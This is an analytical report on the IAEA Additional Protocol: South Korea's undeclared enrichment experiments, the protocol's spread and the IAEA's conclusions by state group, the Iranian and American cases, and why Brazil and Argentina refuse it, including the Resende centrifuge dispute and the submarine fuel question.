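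The state might instead deny that the graphite ever arrived. The address in the supplier's report is then a place that the IAEA has named but the state has not confirmed, and on a literal reading of the protocol, inspectors have fewer rights there. They may take environmental samples, but they may formally look around only if the results leave the question open. Graphite is not nuclear material, so the samples could easily show nothing, and a dishonest government could move the graphite while the laboratory analysed them. Inspectors would see some of the building while taking samples, but a state that lies about the delivery may still face a less intrusive inspection than one that admits it.

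If a company refuses to let inspectors in and the government has no power to force it, the government must quickly offer an alternative, such as the company's records or access to neighboring land. The IAEA then has to judge whether that answers its question.

If the government refuses, it breaks the protocol, and the IAEA must again rely on the special inspection and the Board's power to report the state to the Security Council. The IAEA can also withhold its "broader conclusion", the annual finding that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, because it must settle such questions before drawing that conclusion.

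If Iraq had had a protocol in force in 1990, Hans Blix could have followed up a tip about Al Tarmiya by asking Iraq for an explanation and then for a visit, as a normal part of the IAEA's work.

### South Korea's disclosure in 2004

South Korea signed its protocol in June 1999 and brought it into force on 19 February 2004. On 23 August that year, in connection with its first declaration, it told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon had enriched uranium in 2000. They used lasers that act on uranium-235 atoms in a vapour but not on uranium-238 atoms.

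The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the Director General's report to the Board, states that the scientists began with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and made 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Enrichment reached a maximum of 77 per cent but averaged 10.2 per cent, so the material contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. Inspectors returned three times that autumn, and by November the IAEA knew of four kinds of undeclared work.

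| Undeclared work | Amount | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium | South Korea disclosed it with its first protocol declaration |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | About 0.7 grams of plutonium in the irradiated fuel; South Korea thought the solution it obtained held less than 40 milligrams | Environmental samples from 1997 on; South Korea admitted it in March 2004 |
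| Production of uranium metal, 1980s | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium | Inspectors followed up the August declaration, which had left out some of this work |
| Chemical enrichment, 1979 to 1981 | A very small amount, enriched only to 0.72 per cent | The IAEA asked about it because of open sources |

The work caused alarm because of what the scientists had been learning to do. South Korea had also run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, which it gave up under American pressure, according to the Arms Control Association. In a conclusion published on 26 November (IAEA, 2004), the Board chairman said the failure to report was "of serious concern", but that the quantities were not significant and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

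There is good evidence that the protocol helped expose the laser experiments. The IAEA asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, as a voluntary "transparency measure", and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004, with the protocol in force, South Korea let inspectors in. But it did not allow environmental sampling until it had submitted its declaration, and it still said that the laser research had used no nuclear material.

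That declaration had to cover the institute's laser research even if it involved no nuclear material, so the government had to ask the institute what it had been doing. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the scientists' institute did not tell the science ministry about the experiment until late June 2004, two months before the declaration. Everyone involved also knew that inspectors would soon take samples in the building.

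South Korea already had a duty to report these experiments, however. All of them used nuclear material, so failing to report them broke the safeguards agreement it had had since 1975. The IAEA also found the plutonium work without the protocol. In November 1997 it detected two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from shielded rooms at a research reactor in Seoul, where inspectors already had access. It treated the result cautiously because the method was new, and South Korea acknowledged nothing when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. The IAEA asked for an explanation that December, two months before the protocol took effect, so the protocol can at most have encouraged South Korea to answer.

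How the protocol worked in the laser case depends on who knew about the experiments. South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge, and the IAEA planned to look into this further. If that is true, the protocol made the government investigate its own institute, but if officials did know, it made them think they would probably be caught. Either way, the protocol seems to explain why South Korea disclosed the experiments in August 2004, although the IAEA was already suspicious and might have discovered them later by other means.

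The case also showed that a state can delay access after the protocol takes effect. South Korea kept inspectors from taking samples at the laser centre for the first six months. It had an arguable legal case, because several of the new access rights depend on what a state has declared, and South Korea had not yet declared anything.

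## How the protocol spread, 1997 to 2026

Australia brought the first Additional Protocol into force on 12 December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model text. By the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states where the IAEA applied comprehensive safeguards had a protocol in force, as did the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Most of the states without one have little or nothing to inspect, but a few have substantial nuclear programmes.

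### The count over time

The table covers states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. It uses the entry-into-force dates in the IAEA's *Status List* (2024) and adds the one state whose protocol entered into force in 2025.

| Period | Protocols that entered into force | Total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 | 1 |
| 1998–2004 | 48 | 49 |
| 2005–2011 | 59 | 108 |
| 2012–2018 | 20 | 128 |
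| 2019–2025 | 10 | 138 |

The early totals are somewhat too low because, for thirteen newer members of the European Union (EU), the list uses the date they joined the EU's common protocol, although several already had their own.

The total was 136 at the end of 2023. It rose to 137 with Timor-Leste in 2024 and to 138 with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), read to the IAEA Board in June.

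These are mostly countries where inspectors have little to do. On 30 June 2025, 99 states, more than half of those with comprehensive agreements, had a "small quantities protocol", a separate arrangement that simplifies safeguards for a state with little or no nuclear material (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). A country with no reactors, mines or nuclear industry gives up very little by accepting an Additional Protocol, so the number of acceptances is a poor measure of how much access governments have conceded.

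Not every state that signed the protocol brought it into force. More than 30 states, including Indonesia and South Africa, did so on the day they signed, while the Philippines and Thailand each took over twelve years. At the end of 2024, twelve signatories had still not brought it into force, and three of them, Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, had signed in 2005.

### What the IAEA can conclude about each group

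Every year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement with its conclusions about each group of states. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported the main figures from the statement for 2025, and the European Union gave the Board the same numbers for states with a protocol. The last row of the table follows by subtraction from the total of 182.

| States with comprehensive agreements, 2025 | Number | The IAEA's conclusion |
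|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| No protocol in force | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| No protocol in force, and an outdated small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None for the declared material at several facilities |

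The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for the first group. To do so, it must find no sign that declared material has gone missing or that there are undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. In the second group, the IAEA has the legal rights it needs to look for undeclared work but has not finished its evaluation. In the third, it has only the older agreement, so it limits its conclusion to what the state declared.

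Accepting the protocol therefore does not immediately change what the IAEA concludes about a state. Morocco brought its protocol into force in April 2011, and the first year for which the IAEA drew the broader conclusion about Morocco was 2024. A long wait does not mean that inspectors have found something suspicious.

The broader conclusion also lasts only a year. Ukraine has lost it because the war keeps inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The EU told the Board that the IAEA had found nothing in Ukraine to cause concern about proliferation. A state can cooperate fully and still lose the conclusion, because the IAEA needs physical access as well as consent.

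The 11 states in the fourth row have an older gap in their safeguards. The original small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspended the state's duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything there. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state has to agree to the change, and some still had not done so twenty years later.

### Lighter inspection as a reward

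Germany, Japan and Canada had hoped since Programme 93+2 that wider access would bring fewer routine inspections. The IAEA calls this combination "integrated safeguards". Once it has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can check some declared material, such as spent reactor fuel, less often.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a recent example. In November 2026, Rasheed's *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reported that the country had received the broader conclusion for the fourth year in a row, which allows the IAEA to apply integrated safeguards there.

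To decide where to inspect, a group of IAEA staff works out the routes a state could take to obtain enough material for a weapon, and how long each would take. They call a route near-term if it would take two years or less and long-term if it would take five years or more. A state that already has an enrichment plant could misuse it fairly quickly, whereas a state without one would first have to build one in secret. The IAEA inspects more heavily where a route is short or uses highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. For the steps a state would have to take in secret, the group relies mainly on complementary access and analysis at headquarters.

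The IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states with the broader conclusion by mid-2025. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. These figures compare the latest version with the one before it, so they do not show how much visits fell when a state first moved to integrated safeguards.

The reward, fewer routine inspections, matters most to states that have many of them. It may well have helped persuade Japan, which brought its protocol into force in December 1999 despite its earlier objections. It doesn't explain why dozens of states with almost no nuclear material accepted, since they had hardly any inspections to reduce. It also didn't persuade Brazil and Argentina, though both have enough nuclear industry to benefit from it.

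### The European Union's joint entry into force

The EU's members signed their protocols on 22 September 1998 and brought them into force together on 30 April 2004. The thirteen non-nuclear-weapon states among them shared one protocol with Euratom and the IAEA. It could take effect only when every party had completed its own procedures. That took five and a half years, but the joint protocol brought in Germany, Belgium and Spain, which had all had reservations about the new measures in 1995.

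It also helped spread the protocol. Ten countries joined the EU the next day, and newer members took on the same obligations as they acceded to the common protocol. A government that wanted to join the EU had reasons to accept the protocol that had little to do with safeguards.

### Conditions set by suppliers

Some exporters have made the protocol a condition of nuclear trade. Australia, a major uranium producer, announced in 2005 that it would require the protocol of non-nuclear-weapon states that bought its uranium. A 2009 agreement between the UAE and the United States required the UAE to bring its protocol into force before the United States would license nuclear exports to it. The UAE had signed the protocol in April 2009 and brought it into force in December 2010, while preparing to build its first reactors.

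The UAE case is good evidence that a supplier can influence when a state adopts the protocol, because the UAE wanted something specific and knew what it had to do to get it. Suppliers have less influence when the buyer can go elsewhere. For example, Russia is building reactors in Egypt, which has no protocol.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer now normally needs a protocol in force, but states with a regional inspection arrangement can qualify without one, which suited Brazil and Argentina. The group has not made the protocol a general condition for selling reactors or fuel.

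India accepted a protocol as part of a wider bargain to buy foreign reactors and uranium without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the usual rules in 2008, and the protocol came into force in July 2014. It is much narrower than the model text and deals mainly with reports on nuclear exports.

### Diplomatic pressure

Libya signed in March 2004, three months after announcing that it was giving up a secret weapons programme. Iraq signed in October 2008 and brought its protocol into force four years later. Its new government wanted the Security Council to lift restrictions dating from 1991, and accepting the protocol helped it show that it had broken with the past. Both governments had strong reasons to reassure others, and neither was trying to protect an active weapons programme.

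Japan, the United States and the IAEA have also encouraged acceptance more generally. Since 2000 the IAEA has had a plan for this that gives special attention to states with substantial nuclear activities. In the year to June 2025, however, the states named in its outreach had much smaller nuclear programmes. The IAEA visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. It also held consultations in Geneva, New York and Vienna. Help with drafting laws and filling in declarations can work in such states, where a shortage of officials may be the main obstacle. It is unlikely to persuade a government that has the expertise but objects to the protocol.

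Accepting the protocol can also reassure other governments. A state with a hidden plant risks more by admitting inspectors than a state without one, so acceptance is some evidence of good faith. Refusal is much weaker evidence that a state is hiding something, because a government may dislike the treaty's unequal terms or want to protect industrial secrets.

These pressures often acted on the same government at once, so the entry dates alone cannot show how much each one mattered. The UAE, for example, wanted American exports, had no existing industry to protect and wanted to show that its programme was peaceful.

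### Six states with larger programmes

In March 2009, by one count, six states had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Their record since then is a harder test of the protocol's appeal because they had facilities to inspect.

| State | Position in March 2009 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Board had approved a text in 2004 | Signed in February 2018, but not in force |
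| Argentina | No approved text | No change |
| Brazil | No approved text | No change |
| Egypt | No approved text | No change |
| Iran | Signed in December 2003 | Applied it from 2016 to 2021, but never brought it into force |
| Mexico | Signed in March 2004 | In force since 4 March 2011 |

Only Mexico had brought the protocol into force by the middle of 2026. Over roughly the same period, about 50 other states accepted it, most of them with small nuclear programmes or none. Mexico's effort to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admitted it in 2012, probably gave it a reason to finish ratification.

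Algeria signed its protocol more than thirteen years after the Board approved it. It has not ratified the protocol, so inspectors still have no complementary access there. Brazil and Argentina rely on their mutual inspection system and resent the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's remaining outside that treaty.

Six states are too few to support a general rule, but they show that the protocol could gain 138 acceptances while the governments that objected most changed their positions very little. The IAEA gives special attention in its promotion plan to states with substantial nuclear activities, and among these six it has had one success in seventeen years.

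### The American protocol

The United States signed its protocol on 12 June 1998 and brought it into force on 6 January 2009. The Senate approved it in March 2004, but Congress did not pass the law needed to carry it out until December 2006. That law dealt with the private property problem that had troubled Germany in Committee 24. Under it, the government can ask a court for an administrative search warrant if an owner refuses to admit inspectors.

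The US protocol keeps the national security exclusion that President Clinton announced in 1997, which covers sensitive activities and the places and information connected to them. The IAEA cannot overrule an American decision to use the exclusion. The United States can also use managed access to protect these activities without excluding inspectors altogether.

Non-nuclear-weapon states have no such exclusion. If the IAEA suspects that one of them has a secret enrichment plant at a military base, the protocol still covers the base, whereas the United States could exclude a base of its own because it is military.

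Even with military sites closed, the American protocol can help inspectors trace exports to other countries. It would not help much in checking whether the United States was keeping to a limit on its own military work, because the US government would decide which of that work inspectors could see.

The breadth of their offers may also have affected how quickly the nuclear-weapon states acted. China, whose offer did not include complementary access, brought its protocol into force in March 2002. France and Britain followed in April 2004, and Russia, whose offer was about as limited as China's, in October 2007. The United States, which had made the broadest offer, was last. But American treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so politics may explain the delay just as well as the protocol's breadth.

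### Iran's two periods of voluntary application

Iran signed its protocol on 18 December 2003, after inspectors began investigating its undeclared enrichment work. Britain, France and Germany had persuaded it to sign and to act as though the protocol were already in force. Iran gave inspectors wider access until February 2006, when the Board reported its case to the Security Council and Iran ended this cooperation.

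The second period began with the nuclear agreement of July 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 16 January 2016 under Article 17(b), which lets a state follow the protocol before ratifying it. Iran's government was to ask parliament to ratify it eight years after the agreement was adopted, or sooner if the IAEA reached the broader conclusion first. The Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it reached that conclusion, in the resolution endorsing the deal (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

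Iran never ratified the protocol. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol unless Iran received sanctions relief, and the IAEA records that Iran has not applied it since 23 February 2021. Iran no longer had to report on its centrifuge workshops or admit inspectors to places outside routine inspection.

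In both periods Iran traded access for something it wanted and withdrew it when relations broke down. Voluntary application was still useful, because inspectors had wider access for about seven years in all and kept what they learned after Iran withdrew its permission. But because Iran had not ratified the protocol, it could legally end that access and use that possibility as a bargaining tool.

If Iran had ratified the protocol, withdrawal would have been a breach, but ratification might not have kept inspectors in the country. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, as the IAEA (2026) reported to its Board. The suspension affected inspections under Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, which has been binding for decades. The European Union says Iran cannot suspend that agreement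 under any circumstances.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA announced an agreement to resume inspections. *U.S. Statement* (2025), delivered to the Board that month, called for immediate action and said that Iran should be "fully implementing its Additional Protocol". Earlier Security Council resolutions had called on Iran to ratify the protocol promptly. A later U.S. statement said these resolutions were back in effect by November, which Iran, Russia and China disputed.

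Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reported in mid-2026 that inspectors had been unable to enter some key facilities since June 2025. The IAEA could no longer verify even the highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared and that the agency had been measuring under the older rules.

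### The dispute over a compulsory standard

The EU calls comprehensive safeguards agreements combined with Additional Protocols "the current verification standard" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The case for making that standard compulsory is that the IAEA must check that declarations are complete and often can't do so without a protocol. A voluntary rule also leaves out the governments that most want to avoid inspection, while the states that accept it take on its burdens.

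Many developing countries reply that the treaty requires a safeguards agreement but not the protocol, which a state may accept to build confidence. They object to new duties for states without nuclear weapons while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. This objection is partly about fairness, so better evidence that the protocol works would not answer it.

The parties argue about this at their review conferences, which are normally held every five years. The conferences decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new standard. The final document of the 2010 conference records that many states considered the protocol an integral part of the safeguards system. It also describes acceptance as the "sovereign decision" of each state, and a protocol in force as a legal obligation. The conference encouraged states to apply a protocol provisionally until it enters into force.

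The 2015 conference ended without an agreed document after a dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text because of its wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied. Both conferences worked by consensus, so any progress on the Additional Protocol depended on settling these unrelated disputes.

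The European Union supported a joint working paper on strengthening safeguards for the 2026 conference, which called for active promotion of the protocol. Acceptance remained voluntary after the conference. At the Board meeting in June, the EU presented the standard as its own view and urged the remaining states to conclude protocols "without further delay".

Amending the treaty would not solve the problem. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA Board, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it. Brazil, Argentina or Egypt could decline it as they have declined the protocol. The parties could instead agree by consensus that Article III already requires a protocol, but those three governments would have to agree too.

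## Why Brazil and Argentina decline

Brazil and Argentina both have uranium, enrichment technology and companies that can make nuclear equipment, so the IAEA would have a lot to inspect under a protocol. Both governments argue that their programmes already get extra scrutiny, because each country admits inspectors from the other as well as from the IAEA. Their reasons for refusing the protocol partly differ, and Argentina has come closer to accepting it.

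### Inspectors from next door

During the 1970s and 1980s, each country developed uranium enrichment outside IAEA safeguards, and each had reason to wonder whether the other was working towards a bomb. After military rule ended in both, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In July 1991 the two governments signed an agreement that limits them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sets up a common system for tracking nuclear material. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) runs the system from Rio de Janeiro, and inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

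In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, usually called the Quadripartite Agreement (INFCIRC/435). The text appears in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). The agreement entered into force in March 1994, before either country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the agreement now also serves as the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the treaty requires of them.

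Most of the Quadripartite Agreement follows the standard INFCIRC/153 text, but its Article 1 covers nuclear material in "all nuclear activities" rather than only "peaceful" ones. Fuel for a warship's reactor is therefore covered too.

ABACC applies its own safeguards and passes information to the IAEA, which then verifies ABACC's findings. Article 2 requires this verification to include the IAEA's own measurements and observations, so the IAEA does not have to rely on ABACC's findings alone. The two agencies must avoid duplicating each other's work. A liaison committee of the four parties oversees the arrangement and held its 23rd meeting in Buenos Aires in October 2025, according to ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23° Reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025).

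Inspectors from a former rival have some advantages. An Argentine engineer who has worked on enrichment knows what to look for in a Brazilian enrichment plant, and Argentina would be among the first to suffer if Brazil built a bomb. But the two governments are now partners with a shared interest in defending ABACC, and neither would gain much from embarrassing the other over a small violation. The IAEA's independent measurements guard against inspectors overlooking such violations at declared plants.

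### Whether the arrangement can find undeclared sites

The arrangement gives inspectors little help at places the two states have not declared. The IAEA can request a special inspection, as it can under any comprehensive agreement, but it has no complementary access. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, objects to treating ABACC as a substitute for the protocol, since the protocol is a set of inspection rights and ABACC is an institution. ABACC could take on similar powers only if both governments agreed.

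The idea has some support among people who value ABACC. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, suggests giving ABACC authority to verify that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities in the two countries. Neighbours would then do part of the searching, which might make it easier for both governments to accept. The suggestion also implies that ABACC did not already have that authority after 25 years of work.

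Under Article 9, Brazil, which mines uranium, does not have to tell the IAEA how much concentrate it produces and keeps at home. The same exemption kept Al Qaim's output out of Iraq's reports. With an Additional Protocol in force, Brazil would have to declare the location and output of its mines, and its workshops for centrifuge parts.

Kassenova thinks South American countries have almost no reason to seek nuclear weapons. The region has had no major wars between states for decades, and the competition between Brazil and Argentina never turned into an arms race. That is a good reason to think inspectors with wider access would find nothing alarming. But it depends on a judgement about motives, which can change faster than a country can dismantle an enrichment plant.

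### Brazil's case

Brazil's 1988 constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes and with congressional approval. Brazil is also a party to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. When Congress approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998, it recorded its understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would take effective steps towards eliminating their arsenals. In Brazil's view, it has repeatedly renounced nuclear weapons and opened its nuclear material to two sets of inspectors, while the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their commitment to disarm.

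Brazil turned this complaint into policy in its National Defence Strategy of December 2008. It would not accept additions to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that widened the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Brazilian representatives repeated the position to the Nuclear Suppliers Group early in 2009, according to Hibbs, and asked for a disarmament timetable at the treaty's 2010 review conference. Revised strategies in 2012, 2016 and 2020 kept nuclear technology as one of three sectors that Brazil considers strategic for its defence, alongside space and cyber.

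Brazil also insists that the protocol must remain voluntary. This fits slightly awkwardly with the 2008 policy, because a protocol that a state is free to refuse adds nothing to the treaty. But Brazil worries that the protocol will become compulsory in practice once most states have accepted it. It has some grounds for this, since the European Union already calls the protocol part of the treaty's "current verification standard" and some exporters demand it from their customers.

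The same worry shaped Brazil's part in an argument that began in 2012 over the IAEA's method of evaluating a state as a whole, using all available information. In September 2013, as Kassenova recounts, Brazil asked the Board how the IAEA would respect the differences between states with and without a protocol. Brazil thought a state's "level of cooperation with the Agency" was too subjective a factor, and asked how the IAEA would use public sources and information from third parties. The Secretariat answered in 2014 that the method created no new obligations and would not replace the protocol. It also promised to use technical methods to analyse how a state could obtain nuclear material, without judging the state's intentions. These answers met Brazil's main concerns, but it kept watching how the IAEA applied the method.

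In June 2010 Brazil's minister for strategic affairs, Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, attacked the protocol, saying advanced nuclear states could use it for industrial espionage.

It is unclear how much disarmament matters to Brazil's refusal. In 2010 Brazilian officials said Brazil would be less likely to accept the protocol if the United States failed to ratify New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The US Senate approved New START that December, but Brazil still did not accept the protocol. This is a weak test of Brazil's motives, because New START made modest cuts and Brazil had asked for a timetable for disarmament. The treaty expired in February 2026, so Brazil's condition is now harder to meet than it was in 2010.

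Kassenova thinks both countries worry more about losing access to nuclear technology than about disarmament, because in the 1970s and 1980s the United States pressed suppliers to limit their cooperation with other countries. Her explanation fits the record better because it accounts for Brazil's determination to master enrichment itself, and for why Argentina also refuses the protocol although it makes much less of disarmament. Brazil's complaint about the treaty's unequal terms can be sincere even if it is not the deciding reason.

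The constitutional argument is weaker, because inspections exist in case someone ignores a ban. In September 1990, almost two years after Brazil's constitution took effect, President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft at Cachimbo that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

Hibbs adds a reason that Brazil is less likely to give in public. He says a protocol would oblige Brazil to disclose its stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which could reveal nuclear work it had never declared. The model protocol's waste provision is somewhat narrower, covering material on which safeguards have ended. But inspectors could also take samples anywhere on a nuclear site, and old particles can reveal past experiments, as they did in Seoul. Much of Brazil's early work was done before it accepted safeguards on all its material, so such a discovery might well be embarrassing without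 being evidence of a violation.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's best-known dispute with inspectors arose under the Quadripartite Agreement, not the protocol. It concerned a declared plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, where the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil was installing centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA had to agree on how to inspect the plant before it could start enriching uranium.

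The IAEA wanted inspectors to see the centrifuges and the pipes connecting them, but Brazil had put panels around the machines and refused to take them down. Brazil said the centrifuges contained valuable Brazilian technology, in particular a magnetic system for suspending the spinning rotor, and that inspectors could do their job by measuring what entered and left the plant. The disagreement became public in April 2004, when the United States was campaigning to stop more countries from enriching uranium.

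Measuring the declared flows is not quite enough. Suppose a plant takes in 10 tonnes of natural uranium and produces 1.1 tonnes enriched to 4 per cent, leaving 8.9 tonnes of waste with 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The accounts for this declared material balance, and they would still balance if the operator fed in another 2 tonnes of undeclared uranium between visits and removed everything made from it. An operator could also rearrange the pipes to enrich uranium further than it had declared. Inspectors therefore need to know whether there are hidden points where somebody could add or remove uranium, and how the centrifuges are connected.

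An IAEA team visited Resende in October 2004, and in late November Brazil announced an agreement. Brazil would reduce the panels so that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but the machines would stay hidden. This dealt with the main risk, since any hidden connection would have to join the visible pipes somewhere. Inspectors gave up the chance to judge the size of the machines, which would have helped them estimate independently how much uranium the plant could enrich. The plant opened in 2006.

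Industrial secrecy explains part of Brazil's behaviour. Countries with centrifuges guard the designs closely, partly to keep the technology from spreading, and the Quadripartite Agreement requires the IAEA to take account of the need to preserve "technological secrets". But companies in Europe and Japan also had valuable centrifuges, and they let inspectors into the halls where the machines were running, under rules worked out in the early 1980s. Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide how much of its design had come from abroad. The navy also had military reasons for secrecy, because it had developed the technology partly to fuel a submarine. More than one of these reasons may have applied, and nobody outside the programme can say how much each counted.

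Brazil has only a limited argument against the protocol based on its Resende plant, because inspectors already have access there and the protocol would let Brazil use managed access to protect commercial secrets at any new places opened to them. Brazil's stronger objection, which it raised in 1995, concerns the many private companies that supply its nuclear industry. Brazil would have to list any that make centrifuge parts, and the IAEA could ask to visit one that raised a question. Since Brazil would not show inspectors a finished centrifuge, it is unlikely to welcome them in the workshop that makes the rotors.

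### Fuel for a submarine

The Brazilian navy has been working towards a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s. In 2008 France agreed to help with the hull and other non-nuclear parts, while Brazil would build the reactor and make the fuel. Kassenova notes that nobody had yet worked out how to apply safeguards to such a programme in a country without nuclear weapons. In 2016 she expected a corruption investigation into several large contractors to delay construction.

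Inspectors cannot visit a submarine at sea, and the navy will not want them to study its reactor in port. Fuel may stay inside the vessel for years, while a government could claim that uranium was on board when it had gone elsewhere.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement replaces the standard agreement's paragraph 14 on military uses with "special procedures" for fuel in submarines and other vehicles. The state must tell the IAEA, through ABACC, what it plans to do, and must promise not to use the material in weapons. It must also keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the fuel. The ordinary procedures resume when the material moves to another nuclear activity. But the IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

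Brazil formally opened talks with the IAEA on these special procedures in 2022. Their effect on inspections depends on when they start and stop. If they start when fuel goes into the reactor and stop when it comes out, inspectors can measure the fuel shortly before and after. If they also cover the factory that makes the fuel or the store for used fuel, more uranium would be out of ordinary inspection for longer. Article 13 ties the procedures to the use of the material for propulsion, and Brazil and the IAEA can disagree about which steps that use includes.

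Brazil can conclude these talks without accepting the protocol. Missing fuel would become dangerous if Brazil enriched it further at a secret plant, and the protocol would help inspectors look for such a plant. It would not give them access to the submarine's reactor. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, has had a protocol in force since 1997. The IAEA will therefore know more about what happens outside the submarine program in Australia than in Brazil.

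### The suppliers' rule of 2011

Brazil and Argentina won their most useful recognition from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which both belong. The group's 1978 guidelines asked members to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it had no way to decide what restraint meant. Members began negotiating stricter criteria in 2004. Many wanted to sell only to countries with an Additional Protocol in force, but Brazil, Argentina and South Africa objected.

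Under the compromise Hibbs describes in the late 2008 draft, a buyer would need either a protocol or an IAEA-approved regional arrangement that "operates to achieve the same objective". Everyone understood this to mean ABACC. Turkey blocked the draft in June 2010. It objected to trade limits beyond those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had earlier feared that sellers would use a criterion about regional "stability and security" to refuse to sell to it.

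The version the group adopted in June 2011 was less favorable to ABACC, because the group dropped the statement that a regional arrangement achieves the same objective. A buyer must have a protocol or, "pending this", be applying suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which can include a regional system for accounting and control.

Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the group had recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the protocol, but Piet de Klerk, who chaired the group, said that the protocol was the norm for such exports. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, three specialists whom Kassenova quotes, read "pending this" as expressing hope that the two countries would eventually conclude protocols or at least adopt their main elements. The wording favours their reading, because something that is pending has not yet happened. But it sets no deadline,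 so Brazil and Argentina can qualify indefinitely without doing anything more.

The argument for the rule is that it gives the two countries credit for the assurance they do provide. ABACC's inspectors and the IAEA check all declared material, and both states have opened programmes that they once kept outside safeguards. The rule also affected only sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil already had its own centrifuges, so refusing such sales would have put little pressure on it. And the group works by consensus, so Brazil or Argentina could have blocked a rule that excluded them, leaving the other members with the vague 1978 guidelines for every buyer.

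Hibbs argued in 2010 that the exemption would do more harm than good. He wanted suppliers eventually to require a protocol for all nuclear trade, including reactors and fuel, and thought an exception for two countries with large nuclear programmes would make it much harder to call the protocol a global standard. It could also encourage other countries to ask for exemptions. He suggested that suppliers correct the draft or put it aside, since many were already following the new criteria in practice, and then concentrate on agreeing that every buyer needed a protocol.

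His alternative faced the same obstacle, because Brazil and Argentina could have blocked a general requirement too. It is therefore hard to show that the suppliers gave up much leverage over these two countries in 2011. They did weaken their case for the protocol, because Brazil can now quote an official text when anyone calls it indispensable, and the group has still not made it a condition for selling reactors or fuel. Neither country has accepted a protocol in the fifteen years since, but neither was close to doing so before the rule, so the delay is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

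### Argentina's exports and its partner

In a University of Brasília dissertation on the years from 1995 to 2008, Costa finds that Brazil used its nuclear diplomacy after 2000 to seek technological independence and international status, while Argentina sought foreign markets. Despite these different aims, both countries rejected the protocol.

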